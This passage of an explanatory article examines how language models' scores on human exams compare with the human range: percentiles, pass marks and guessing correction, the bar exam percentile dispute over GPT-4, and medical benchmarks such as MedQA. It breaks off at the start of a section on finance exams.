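# Language models crossing the human range on academic and professional exams

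## How an exam places a machine within the human range

Language models are computer programs that read and write text. Since about 2020, researchers have tested them on exams written for people: bar exams for lawyers, licensing exams for doctors, university entrance exams and broad tests of academic knowledge. At first the models did little better than random guessing on many of these tests. By 2026 they scored above most human candidates, and on some tests above all of them. Exams are convenient for comparing models with people because thousands of people have taken them and an examining body has set a passing score. Interpreting a model's score takes more care than interpreting a student's, because the model may reach its answers in a different way, or the questions may have been in its training data.

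### What a language model is, and how it sits an exam

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during pre-training. In pre-training, a computer runs through an enormous body of text, has the model predict each next token, measures the error (the "loss"), and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Nobody marks which facts matter, but if knowing some anatomy helps to predict the next line of a medical textbook, pre-training tends to build some anatomy into the parameters.

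Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgments of its answers, so that it follows instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model made in these two stages. The second stage had little effect on its exam results. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, L is the final loss, c is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative. If b were −0.1 (an invented value), ten times the compute would shrink the part of the loss above c by about a fifth. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and the curve predicted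 GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. The company could also predict results on part of a programming test, but it wrote that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Because loss is not an exam score, finding out whether a model passes an exam still requires giving it the exam.

To test GPT-4, for example, OpenAI's staff collected recent official papers, or bought practice papers where no official ones were public. For a multiple-choice section, they gave the model a few solved questions of the same kind, then the new question with its options. The model wrote out an explanation, and the staff took its answer letter from that. They adjusted their method on one paper, then ran the model once on a second, held-back paper for the score. For essays, they gave the model the task as a plain instruction, and one or two contractors with experience of grading such essays marked the result. They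 marked other written answers against the official published rubrics. Where a question had a picture, GPT-4 received the picture too, which could affect the score considerably. On the quantitative part of the GRE, the American graduate-school admission test, it scored 163 out of 170 with images and 157 without. Finally, the staff combined the section scores using each exam's published method.

### The marks on the scale

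The human range on a test runs from the score of an untrained person to that of the best human candidates. Five reference points divide this range. The chance score is what random guessing earns, 25% when every question has four options, and a person who knows nothing about the subject will score close to it. Essays have no meaningful chance score, because random words earn nothing. The pass mark is the score at which an examining body grants a licence or a place. The median candidate scores above half the field and below the other half. The expert is a specialist in the subject who has often never sat the exam, so the expert's score has to be measured or estimated separately. The best candidate sets the top of the range.

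Chance is always at the bottom of the range and the best candidate at the top, but the order of the pass mark, the median candidate and the expert varies between exams. If most candidates pass a licensing exam, its pass mark lies below the median candidate. If a university admits only a small fraction of its applicants, the pass mark on its entrance exam lies far above the median. A model can therefore pass an exam without beating the average candidate, or the reverse. Experts don't always outscore candidates either. A chemist who last opened a school textbook thirty years ago might well score lower than a seventeen-year-old who has spent the spring on past papers.

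### Raw accuracy, scaled score, percentile

Raw accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI models, report only this figure. Examining bodies trust it less. On the Multistate Bar Examination, the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in most American states, the raw score is the number of correct answers out of 175. The Bar Examiner, the magazine of the organization that produces the test, quotes a testing specialist's view that raw scores "tell you little", and the organization has not reported them to the states since February 2014.

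Some versions of an exam are harder than others. The State Bar of California's *Scaling Explained* describes how examiners correct for this through a process called equating. Each new version includes some old questions of known difficulty. Examiners compare how current and earlier candidates did on those questions to measure how much the groups differ in ability, which lets them separate that difference from the difficulty of the new questions. They then convert raw scores to scaled scores, which on this exam run from about 40 to 200, so that the same scaled score represents the same proficiency at every sitting. A candidate with 120 correct answers on a hard version can get the same scaled score as one with 125 on an easier version.

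A percentile is the share of a reference group of test-takers who scored lower. It depends on the group, so a score of 70 out of 100 might be at the 90th percentile among first-year students and the 30th among those about to graduate. Equal differences in score also don't correspond to equal differences in percentile. OpenAI put GPT-4's 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE at about the 80th percentile and its 169 on the verbal part at about the 99th. Both scales stop at 170, but far more people score near the top of the quantitative one. Schwartz (2026), in The Bar Examiner, repeats a long-standing warning from bar examiners that people easily misunderstand percentile-type measures, and that decisions about licences should rest on scaled total scores. That seems right, since a licence ought to depend on what a candidate can do and not on who else took the exam that day. Percentiles are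 better suited to showing where a machine stands among people.

### Correcting for guessing

A raw score on a multiple-choice test also contains some luck. Suppose a candidate knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, and each question has m options. The expected score s is then k + (1 − k)/m: everything known, plus one in m of the remainder. Solving for k gives

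k = (s − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

On a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, a candidate who knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 will get 10 of the guesses right on average, for an expected score of 70%. The formula then gives 0.45/0.75, or 0.60, which is the fraction known. The number of correct guesses typically varies by a little under three either way, so this candidate will often score anywhere from 67% to 73%, and the formula will give anywhere from 0.56 to 0.64.

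Testers have long used the same correction in another form. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives it as the number right minus W/(C − 1), where W is the number wrong and C is the number of options per question. For the invented candidate, that is 70 − 30/3, again 60. The two forms agree whenever the candidate answers every question. *MuseBench* (2026), an AI benchmark on the audiovisual arts, also applies the correction, under the name "chance-adjusted accuracy". It does so question by question because the number of options varies.

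The formula's weak point is its assumption that a candidate either knows the answer or has no clue, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". Real candidates can often rule out an option or two. If the invented candidate could rule out two wrong options on each of the 40 unknown questions, 20 of the guesses would succeed, the score would be 80, and the formula would give 73% known instead of 60%. Misinformation has the opposite effect, since a candidate who firmly believes a wrong option does worse than a blind guesser. Frary also warns against reading the corrected figure as the score the person would have earned on a fill-in-the-blank test, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

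So k is best taken as a measure of distance from chance. When everyone answers every question, using k instead of raw scores leaves rankings and percentiles unchanged, because it shifts and stretches all scores alike. It does help in comparing tests with different numbers of options. A raw score of 55% gives k = 0.40 with four options and k = 0.50 with ten.

### Exams for machines before large language models

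Researchers gave exams to machines well before language models did well on them. The most ambitious attempt was the Todai Robot, which Japan's National Institute of Informatics started in 2011 and named after the University of Tokyo's common short name. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives the project's targets as a high score on the National Center Test, the standardised multiple-choice exam for university admission, by 2016, and a pass in the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2021.

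The robot was a collection of programs. Teams from universities and companies chose the subjects that suited their research, and the National Institute of Informatics counted the best result in each subject as the robot's. In 2016 it scored 525 out of 950 on a commercial mock of the Center Test (National Institute of Informatics, *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上*, 2016). Japanese schools express such results as a deviation value, on a scale where the average is 50 and each standard deviation is ten points (Fujitsu, 2016). The robot's 57.1 put it 0.71 standard deviations above the mean of the 120,582 candidates who took the same set of papers. If their marks followed a bell curve, it was ahead of about three quarters of them.

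That score gave the robot an estimated 80% chance of a place in at least one department at 535 of Japan's 756 universities, though only 23 of those were national or public. Its target was the University of Tokyo, where candidates were said to need at least 80%, or 760 points on this paper, according to Business Standard's *Japanese robot flunks top university entry exam*. The robot scored above the median candidate but 235 points below that mark.

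The robot's total also combined very uneven scores across subjects. In world history it got 77 out of 100, where the average was 44.8, and in English listening it got 14 out of 50, where the average was 26.3. On a separate mock of Tokyo's written exam, it solved four of the six mathematics problems for science applicants completely and automatically, for a deviation value of 76.2, but earned 3 points out of 20 on the long history essay, below the students' average of 4.6. On the two multiple-choice mathematics papers, people filled gaps in the program's dictionary and cleared up ambiguities. Without that help it would have scored 43 on each instead of 70 and 59, below the average candidate both times. In physics, people translated the questions into a formal notation by hand.

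On the day of these results, the team gave up its goal of passing the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the total score had barely changed in a year, and that the project's leader, Noriko Arai, said AI was bad at questions that require it to "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". Language models' results on Japanese entrance exams between 2024 and 2026 tested that judgment.

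Aristo, a project of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, worked on school science, using the New York State Regents exams. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported scores of 91.6% on the exam for eighth-graders, who are about fourteen, and over 83% on the twelfth-grade exam. The best system of 2016 had scored 59.3% on the eighth-grade exam. Corrected for guessing, the eighth-grade score rose from about 46% to about 89%. The state counts an overall mark above 85% as meeting its standards "with distinction", although that mark includes laboratory work, which Aristo could not do.

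Aristo answered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and these make up roughly a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Its result on those questions looks solid. It averaged 93.3% on eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not in the project's data, and a version that saw only the answer options scored 38% across all the test sets, not far above chance. But Aristo scored 6% on a simple counting test it had not been trained for, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it kept choosing "three," which was rarely right.

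Aristo combined eight solvers. Some searched a body of text for a sentence linking the question to an option, some reasoned over stored facts, and two used the pre-trained language models BERT and RoBERTa, which the team had trained further on exam questions. The overall score depended mostly on those two. Four years later, GPT-4 had no special training for the exams it took.

Clark and colleagues open by contrasting exams with chess, Go and poker, which machines had already mastered. Exams came to be compared with such games because the games provided the first long records of machines crossing the human range. In chess, machines took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

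## Percentiles: what changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI published exam scores for GPT-4 beside those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT. The bar exam drew the most attention. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile of test-takers and GPT-4 at about the 90th. Later checks have mostly supported GPT-4's score but not its percentile, which came from comparing it with an unusually weak group of candidates.

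Since a percentile depends on its reference group, write P_G(s) for the percentile of a score s within a group G. If G mixes two kinds of candidate, A and B, and a share w of them belong to A, then

P_G(s) = w·P_A(s) + (1 − w)·P_B(s).

Adding weaker candidates to the group raises the percentile of every score, even though nobody's answers have changed. Bar candidates include first-time takers and a weaker group who have already failed the exam, and the proportions change with the season.

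### OpenAI's exam table

OpenAI tested both models on more than thirty exams and contests. The rows below include the largest percentile gains and the main cases with no change.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Verbal | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) |
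| GRE Quantitative | 147 of 170 (about 25th) | 163 of 170 (about 80th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP English Language | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| Codeforces programming contests | rating 260 (below 5th) | rating 392 (below 5th) |
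| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |

The rise in biology is the most striking. Students have to qualify for the semifinal, so the reference group is already strong, and GPT-4 scored at the top of it with only 58% of the marks. OpenAI ran the exam once, on a December 2022 version of the model, and had no second exam on which to adjust its method.

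GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on any of the three tests of English writing. Grading might explain part of this, since one or two contractors marked each essay. But the essays can't fully explain GPT-4's poor AP English Language grade, because it also answered only 51% of that exam's multiple-choice questions correctly.

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, rates entrants on a scale like the one used in chess. OpenAI simulated entering each model in ten recent contests, with ten attempts per problem, and calculated the rating the model would settle at if it kept performing the same way. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which gave it a rating of zero and lowered its average. On its best single contest, GPT-4 reached about 1,300 and GPT-3.5 about 1,000. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 but remained in the bottom 5%.

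On the AMC 10, where each correct answer earns six points, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 because it got five of the 25 questions right instead of six. Each question has five options, so a blind guesser would also get five right on average. On the AMC 12, the version for older students, GPT-3.5 scored 30, in the 4th–8th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 60, in the 45th–66th. OpenAI had to estimate the percentiles for both contests from the previous year's score distributions.

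### Wide bands and missing pictures

The AP exams (Advanced Placement, college-level courses for American secondary-school students) are graded in whole numbers from 1 to 5. Candidates with the same grade are tied, so each grade covers a band of percentiles. The bottom of the band is the share of candidates with a lower grade, and the top is the share with that grade or a lower one. On AP English Language, a 2 covers the 14th to the 44th percentile. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got a 2, so GPT-4 could have written a considerably better paper without any change in its reported percentiles.

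The percentile bands also make the rises imprecise. On AP Macroeconomics, GPT-3.5 got a 2 (33rd–48th percentile) and GPT-4 got a 5 (84th–100th), so the true rise could be anywhere from 36 to 67 percentile points. The same grade covers different percentiles on different exams. A 4 begins at the 71st percentile in Chemistry but at the 43rd in Calculus BC, because so many Calculus BC students do well.

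OpenAI plotted the lower end of each percentile band in its chart of the results, "to be conservative", which makes even the best possible grade look modest. GPT-4's 5 in AP Biology appears at the 85th percentile, the highest position possible on that exam, because 15% of candidates get a 5. The choice doesn't affect the bar exam, for which OpenAI gave a single approximate figure.

GPT-3.5 could read only text, which complicates its comparison with GPT-4 on exams that include images. In multiple-choice sections, its prompt contained a tag with a meaningless file name in place of each image. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without images. On GRE Quantitative, GPT-4 reached about the 62nd percentile without images, 37 points above GPT-3.5, and images added another 18 points. Images also added two scaled points on the LSAT and two correct answers on the AMC 12. GPT-4 did slightly worse with images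 on the AMC 10, by one question, and on the chemistry olympiad's local exam, by two, but these differences are small enough to be noise. For written answers, OpenAI's staff described the images in words and used one score for both conditions.

### How GPT-4 sat the bar exam

Two legal scholars and two people from the legal software company Casetext, not OpenAI, tested GPT-4 on the bar exam. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) gives the details. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states share, takes twelve hours and is worth 400 points. The 200 multiple-choice questions of the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) are worth 200 points, six essays are worth 120, and two performance tests are worth 80. In each performance test, the candidate writes something like a legal memo from a file of supplied documents.

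For the multiple-choice part, the team bought a full-length practice exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the test. OpenAI checked the bar questions against GPT-4's training data and reported finding none of them. The team ran each model three times with each prompt and setting and averaged the results. Three small GPT-3 models scored between 8.5% and 23.9%, at or below chance, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 34.2%. GPT-3.5 scored 45.1%, ChatGPT 49.2% and GPT-4 75.7%. Corrected for guessing, ChatGPT's score corresponds to knowing about 32% of the answers and GPT-4's to about 68%.

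*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found GPT-3.5 about 17 points behind human candidates on the MBE and guessed that a model might pass within 18 months. GPT-4 did so about three months after the paper appeared in December 2022. It beat the students' average, which was 68% on the examiners' own practice platform, and outscored them in five of the seven subjects. Its lead was largest in evidence, where it scored 85.2% to the students' 65%. Students did better in constitutional law and in torts, the law of civil wrongs. GPT-4 ranked the correct option last of the four on about 15% of torts questions.

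A law professor and a practising attorney from the team marked the written parts together, giving GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests. This converted to 84 points out of 120 for the essays and 56 out of 80 for the performance tests. With 157 for the multiple-choice part, the total was 297, while OpenAI reported 298. State pass marks range from 260 to 273, so either total passes everywhere the exam is used.

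The team mainly compared scores with pass marks. Its March 2023 draft mentioned a percentile only in a footnote, which referred to a chart from a recent sitting. OpenAI's report had listed sources for its other percentiles but none for the bar exam.

### One score and four reference groups

*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) investigates the source of GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile result on the Uniform Bar Exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners publishes no percentiles for the whole exam, but Illinois published charts for its own similar exam until it adopted the uniform one in July 2019. Its February 2019 chart put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On the July 2018 chart, GPT-4's 298 falls at about the 68th percentile.

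July candidates also include repeaters (about 23% nationally), so Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers only and among those who passed. His estimates for each part of the exam follow.

| Reference group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written parts (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
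| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows need a model of how first-timers' scores spread, because nobody publishes the distribution. Martínez assumed a bell curve. First-timers average 143.8 on the MBE, and examiners scale the written parts to have about the same average, so he took the mean for the whole exam as μ = 143.8 + 143.8 = 287.6. He estimated the standard deviation σ from New York's pass mark, x = 266, and the share of first-timers who fail there. That share determines z, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the pass mark, so σ = (x − μ)/z. A σ of about 35 points reproduces the percentiles he published.

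GPT-4's score is (298 − 287.6)/35, or 0.30 standard deviations above the mean, and 62% of a bell curve lies below that point. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone under 270, the most common pass mark. This is half a standard deviation below the mean, so the cut removes about 31% of candidates. GPT-4 scored higher than (0.62 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or about 45%, of the rest. The same steps explain its low percentile on the written parts. Of the 42% of first-timers who scored below GPT-4 on those parts, about three quarters were under 135, his cut-off for that half of the exam, so removing them leaves few who scored below GPT-4.

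Among people who passed the exam, Martínez puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile in his abstract and the 45th in his results. The difference probably comes from a change of method, since a footnote in the published article says an earlier version estimated the standard deviation differently. The abstract of another version of *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, on the preprint site SSRN, put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile among first-time takers. That implies a standard deviation of about 31, which gives the 48th percentile among passers. The published method gives the 45th.

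These estimates are reasonably consistent. If 23% of July candidates are repeaters, and a score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile among first-timers and the 68th among everyone, it would be at about the 88th among repeaters. This check is rough because it combines an Illinois chart with national figures, but it shows how the same score could be near the 90th percentile in a group made up mostly of repeaters. GPT-3.5's percentile hardly depends on the group. Martínez placed its score of 213 at the 1st or 2nd percentile in both Illinois months and among first-timers, below OpenAI's figure of the 10th. By his figures, the rise among first-timers was still very large, from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd.

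The right comparison group depends on the question. Interviewed for the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez favoured first-time takers, or those who passed if the aim is to compare the model with lawyers. First-time takers seem the better choice for placing a model within the human range, since each person counts once and nobody is excluded for doing badly. Martínez himself points out that candidates gain almost nothing by beating the pass mark, so the scores of those who passed are a poor guide to how well they could have done.

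In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had thrown out high essay scores for GPT-4 and had used results from before the pandemic, when, by anecdotal evidence, law students were learning more. Neither point deals with the objection that February candidates are mostly repeaters. Reuters noted that in Illinois, 68% of candidates had passed the latest July exam and 43% the latest February one. On Martínez's curve, the 90th percentile of first-timers is at about 332 points. With 158 from multiple choice, GPT-4 would have needed about 174 out of 200 on the written parts to reach it, and Katz and Bommarito's team gave it 140.

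### Why a few points move a percentile so far

Scores are concentrated around the average, so a candidate who gains a few points there passes many people. With a mean of 287.6 and a standard deviation of 35, going from 288 to 298 raises a candidate from about the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Going from 358 to 368, two standard deviations further up, raises a candidate only from about the 98th to the 99th. The candidate in the middle passes roughly ten times as many people with the same ten-point gain.

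Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result by repeating the original procedure with more runs, fifty in total across five settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, against the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had reported, and temperature made no significant difference. He then varied the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt set out the desired format and included several bar questions with worked answers. Those results convert to scaled scores of 150 and 164, which are the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test-takers, and the 48th and 82nd among those who passed.

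A given gain in score produces a larger jump in percentile when human scores are close together. Plastic surgery trainees in the United States sit an annual test of what they have learned. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5*, a 2023 comparison of the two models on the 2021 exam, reported scores of 51% for GPT-3.5 and 78% for GPT-4. It used the official table for 1,255 trainees to convert those scores to the 3rd and 97th percentiles. If the trainees' scores followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was only about seven percentage points. GPT-4 answered about 50% more questions correctly than GPT-3.5, which was enough to move from behind nearly all of the trainees to ahead of nearly all of them. In such a case, a percentile gives rank accurately but exaggerates the change in what the model can do.

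### The dispute over the written answers

Half of the 298 points came from the essays and performance tests. Martínez had much less confidence in that half and made three objections to the grading. GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points on the bar exam, far more than the 48 it gained on the LSAT. The bar exam gain was also odd because GPT-4 did not improve on any of the writing tests. Other researchers had found that GPT-4 scored below average on law school exams.

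The graders of GPT-4's answers had no formal rubric, whereas official graders work from detailed guidelines and a sheet of the points each answer should make. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland. The state doesn't disclose what scores those answers received, and describes them as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones, so they are a loose standard for deciding between a 4 and a 5.

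Martínez also objected that the graders, though experienced lawyers, knew whose answers they were marking and reported no training in marking bar exams. Official graders first mark the same thirty essays independently, then compare results until they agree on what each mark means. The team did give some samples to outside lawyers without identifying the writer, and those lawyers gave scores as high as the team's or higher. Martínez replied that these lawyers had no rubric or training either.

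The conversion of GPT-4's written marks to points is also doubtful. Its 84 and 56 are exactly 4.2/6 of the points available, but examiners scale written marks to the spread of that sitting's MBE scores, so a 4.2 is worth more in a year when most essays are weak. Without the other candidates' marks, nobody can say how far its total of 140 is from the score GPT-4 would have received.

Katz and colleagues accepted that they could not reproduce the official procedure. They said that they had debated each mark and leaned towards the lower one, and they published every answer so that readers could judge. They also reported GPT-4's mistakes, which included miscalculating how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and misapplying the rule against perpetuities, a notoriously confusing limit on how long a gift of property can remain unsettled. Their main defence was that GPT-4 scored 28 points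 above the most common pass mark, so it would still have passed if its written score had dropped from 140 to 112.

That defence supports the claim in their title, which Martínez largely agrees with, but it doesn't justify a percentile. He calculated that scoring only nine points lower on the written half would drop GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers on that half, and to below the 5th among those who passed. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), on training a smaller model for the MBE, repeats his criticisms and adds that Katz and colleagues presented only GPT-4's best performances. That is wrong for the multiple-choice questions, where Katz and colleagues reported averages over all runs and Martínez got the same figure.

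### Later models on bar exams

The MBE has become an ordinary benchmark. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) tested GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, on the examiners' twenty sample questions, and it answered 15 (75%) correctly. That is close to GPT-4's 75.7%, but twenty questions are too few to show whether the model had improved. A model that would average 85% on such questions would still get 15 or fewer right about one time in six. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting large models to specialist fields, still used 608 MBE questions in August 2026.

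The gap between choosing answers and writing them is clearer in tests on other countries' exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top-scoring human candidates on Indian legal exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best human score on every multiple-choice paper, by an average of 19.8 points on the entrance exam for Delhi's judicial service. On the written exam for lawyers who want to file cases at India's Supreme Court, five graders each marked Gemini's answers and a human's on three papers. All five gave the human the higher total, 228 to 203 on average.

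*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports how legal experts marked models' answers to the exam's writing task. The answers averaged 25.6 out of 100, and none earned the top grade. OpenAI's o3 scored about 30 with every prompting method tested, and Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1 when given the relevant statutes. Both models were at least a year old by then.

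Newer models did better on three essay questions from the Thai bar exam, where the conventional pass mark is 15 out of 30. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, within a point of the second-best of 42 students. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five models scored between 8 and 12. The study counts two of the eight models as passing, but GPT-5.4 Pro's score is also above the pass mark. Including it, three of the eight models passed (38%), compared with 15 of the 42 students (36%).

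## Pass marks: medical and other licensing exams

Bodies that license doctors or reactor operators need to know whether a candidate can practise safely, so their pass marks, unlike percentiles, do not depend on how other candidates score.

Expert judges usually decide where that score lies. In one common method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, a panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that this person would answer correctly. If p_ij is judge j's estimate for question i, then with n questions and J judges

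pass mark = (1/nJ) Σ p_ij,

the average of all the estimates. If the judges gave the imagined candidate an 80% chance on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, the pass mark would be 60%. In principle everyone can pass, or nobody. An expert baseline is a measurement of how well specialists do on the same questions, and it normally lies well above the pass mark.

Benchmarks seldom come with an official pass mark, so researchers borrow or estimate one. On MedQA, the main medical benchmark, they use 60% as the pass mark and 87% as the expert score. Corrected for guessing, those scores correspond to knowing about 47% and 83% of the answers.

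### The US medical licensing exam and MedQA

Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three steps. MedQA, which Jin and colleagues described in 2021, collects questions similar to those on the exam. Its English test set has 1,273 questions with four options each. A typical question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment.

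The most useful single record of scores is in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026). They took the results up to 2023 from earlier work and ran the later models themselves in September 2026. The table gives a selection, with release dates for the later models. MedMCQA is a similar benchmark built from Indian medical entrance exams.

| Model | Date | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
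| Best specially trained system | 2022 | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| Codex | 2022 | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.1% | 73.7% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 2023 | 86.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 89.9% | 79.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | May 2025 | 92.0% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 94.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| *Pass mark* | | 60% | 50% |
| *Expert baseline* | | 87% | 90% |

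Codex, an OpenAI model built for writing code, passed MedQA by two or three questions without any medical training. The prompt contained five solved questions with the reasoning written out, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before choosing an answer. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, first took such models over the pass mark.

Early in 2023, Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT performed at or near the pass mark on the USMLE. Nori and colleagues then found that GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the pass mark, again without medical training or specialised prompts. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted to medicine, did about as well as GPT-4 on MedQA, and both scored within a point of the expert baseline.

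Codex reached the pass mark in 2022, and GPT-4, published in March 2023, scored within a point of the experts, so that step took at most 15 months. MedGemma 27B beat the expert baseline in May 2025, 26 months after GPT-4, but an earlier model may have done so much sooner, because the table includes no leading model from 2024. It is harder to date when models first scored above chance, because the best specially trained system of 2022 already answered about a third of the questions correctly after correction for guessing.

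### What reasoning added

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, without a prompt that tells them to. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, measured the effect of reasoning on MedQA scores in October 2026. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 94.5% with reasoning switched on and 85.0% with it switched off. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high changed three other models' scores by between −0.9 and +1.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

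The way a model answers may also explain why the two studies conflict. Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study but only 83.8% in Freyer and colleagues', on the same 1,273 questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal had the models reason step by step, while Freyer and colleagues told them to return only an answer letter. The teams also used different hosting companies in some cases, so the prompt may not be the whole cause. The six-point difference is larger than the gaps between the leading models, and it would move Maverick from above the expert baseline to below it.

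The highest scores Freyer and colleagues recorded were 96.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference of one question. All 28 model set-ups they tested beat MedQA's 60% pass mark, and 16 beat its 87% expert baseline. The pass mark therefore no longer separates current models from one another, and the expert baseline separates only the weaker ones from the rest.

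### Fourteen models and two expert baselines

The 14 models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested ranged from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, not counting two whose developers don't disclose their size. All 14 cleared the pass marks on both MedQA and MedMCQA. The smallest, MedGemma 4B, scored 85.6% on MedQA. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B from July 2024, scored 67.5%, about seven points more than Codex in 2022.

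Ten of the 14 models beat the expert baseline on MedQA, but none did on MedMCQA, where experts score 90% and the best two models scored 83.8%. MedMCQA questions mostly test a single fact from one of 21 subjects, whereas MedQA questions describe a case. Progress on MedMCQA has also been slower. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) gives 57.6% for Flan-PaLM, an earlier Google model with 540 billion parameters, a score already above the 50% pass mark.

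Errors in the answer key might account for some of the shortfall. All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison missed the same 48 of the 1,000 MedMCQA questions, and some of those questions have garbled options. But even if all 48 had wrong answers in the key, the best models would have answered only 838 of the other 952 correctly, or 88%. The expert baseline would probably rise too, if the experts had lost marks on the same questions.

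Nananukul and Kejriwal also removed the answer options from MedQA, MedMCQA and a third set of clinical cases, MedBullets. The models had to write their own answers, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded them against the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 points. A veterinarian who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 49, so bad grading doesn't explain the fall.

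The result shows that a multiple-choice score depends heavily on seeing the options. It is weaker evidence about medical knowledge, because some questions have no definite answer without the options. For example, many true statements would fit the MedMCQA question "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Doctors would lose marks on such questions too, but Nananukul and Kejriwal did not give them the open questions, so it is unknown how many.

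Last, they tested whether the models had already seen the questions in training by showing each model only the answer options and having it write the question. The best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. On average, the twelve models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others. If memory caused all of that 7.4-point gap, it would add about two points to the score of a model that could reconstruct a quarter of the questions, too little to turn any of the passes into a fail. But the test can miss questions that a model has seen and can't reproduce, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect.

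### Finance and accountancy

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, for people who manage investments, has three exams. Level I has separate multiple-choice questions, Level II has multiple-choice questions about longer cases, and Level III has cases with both multiple-choice and written answers. Each multiple-choice question has three options, so random guessing gets about 33% of them right on average.

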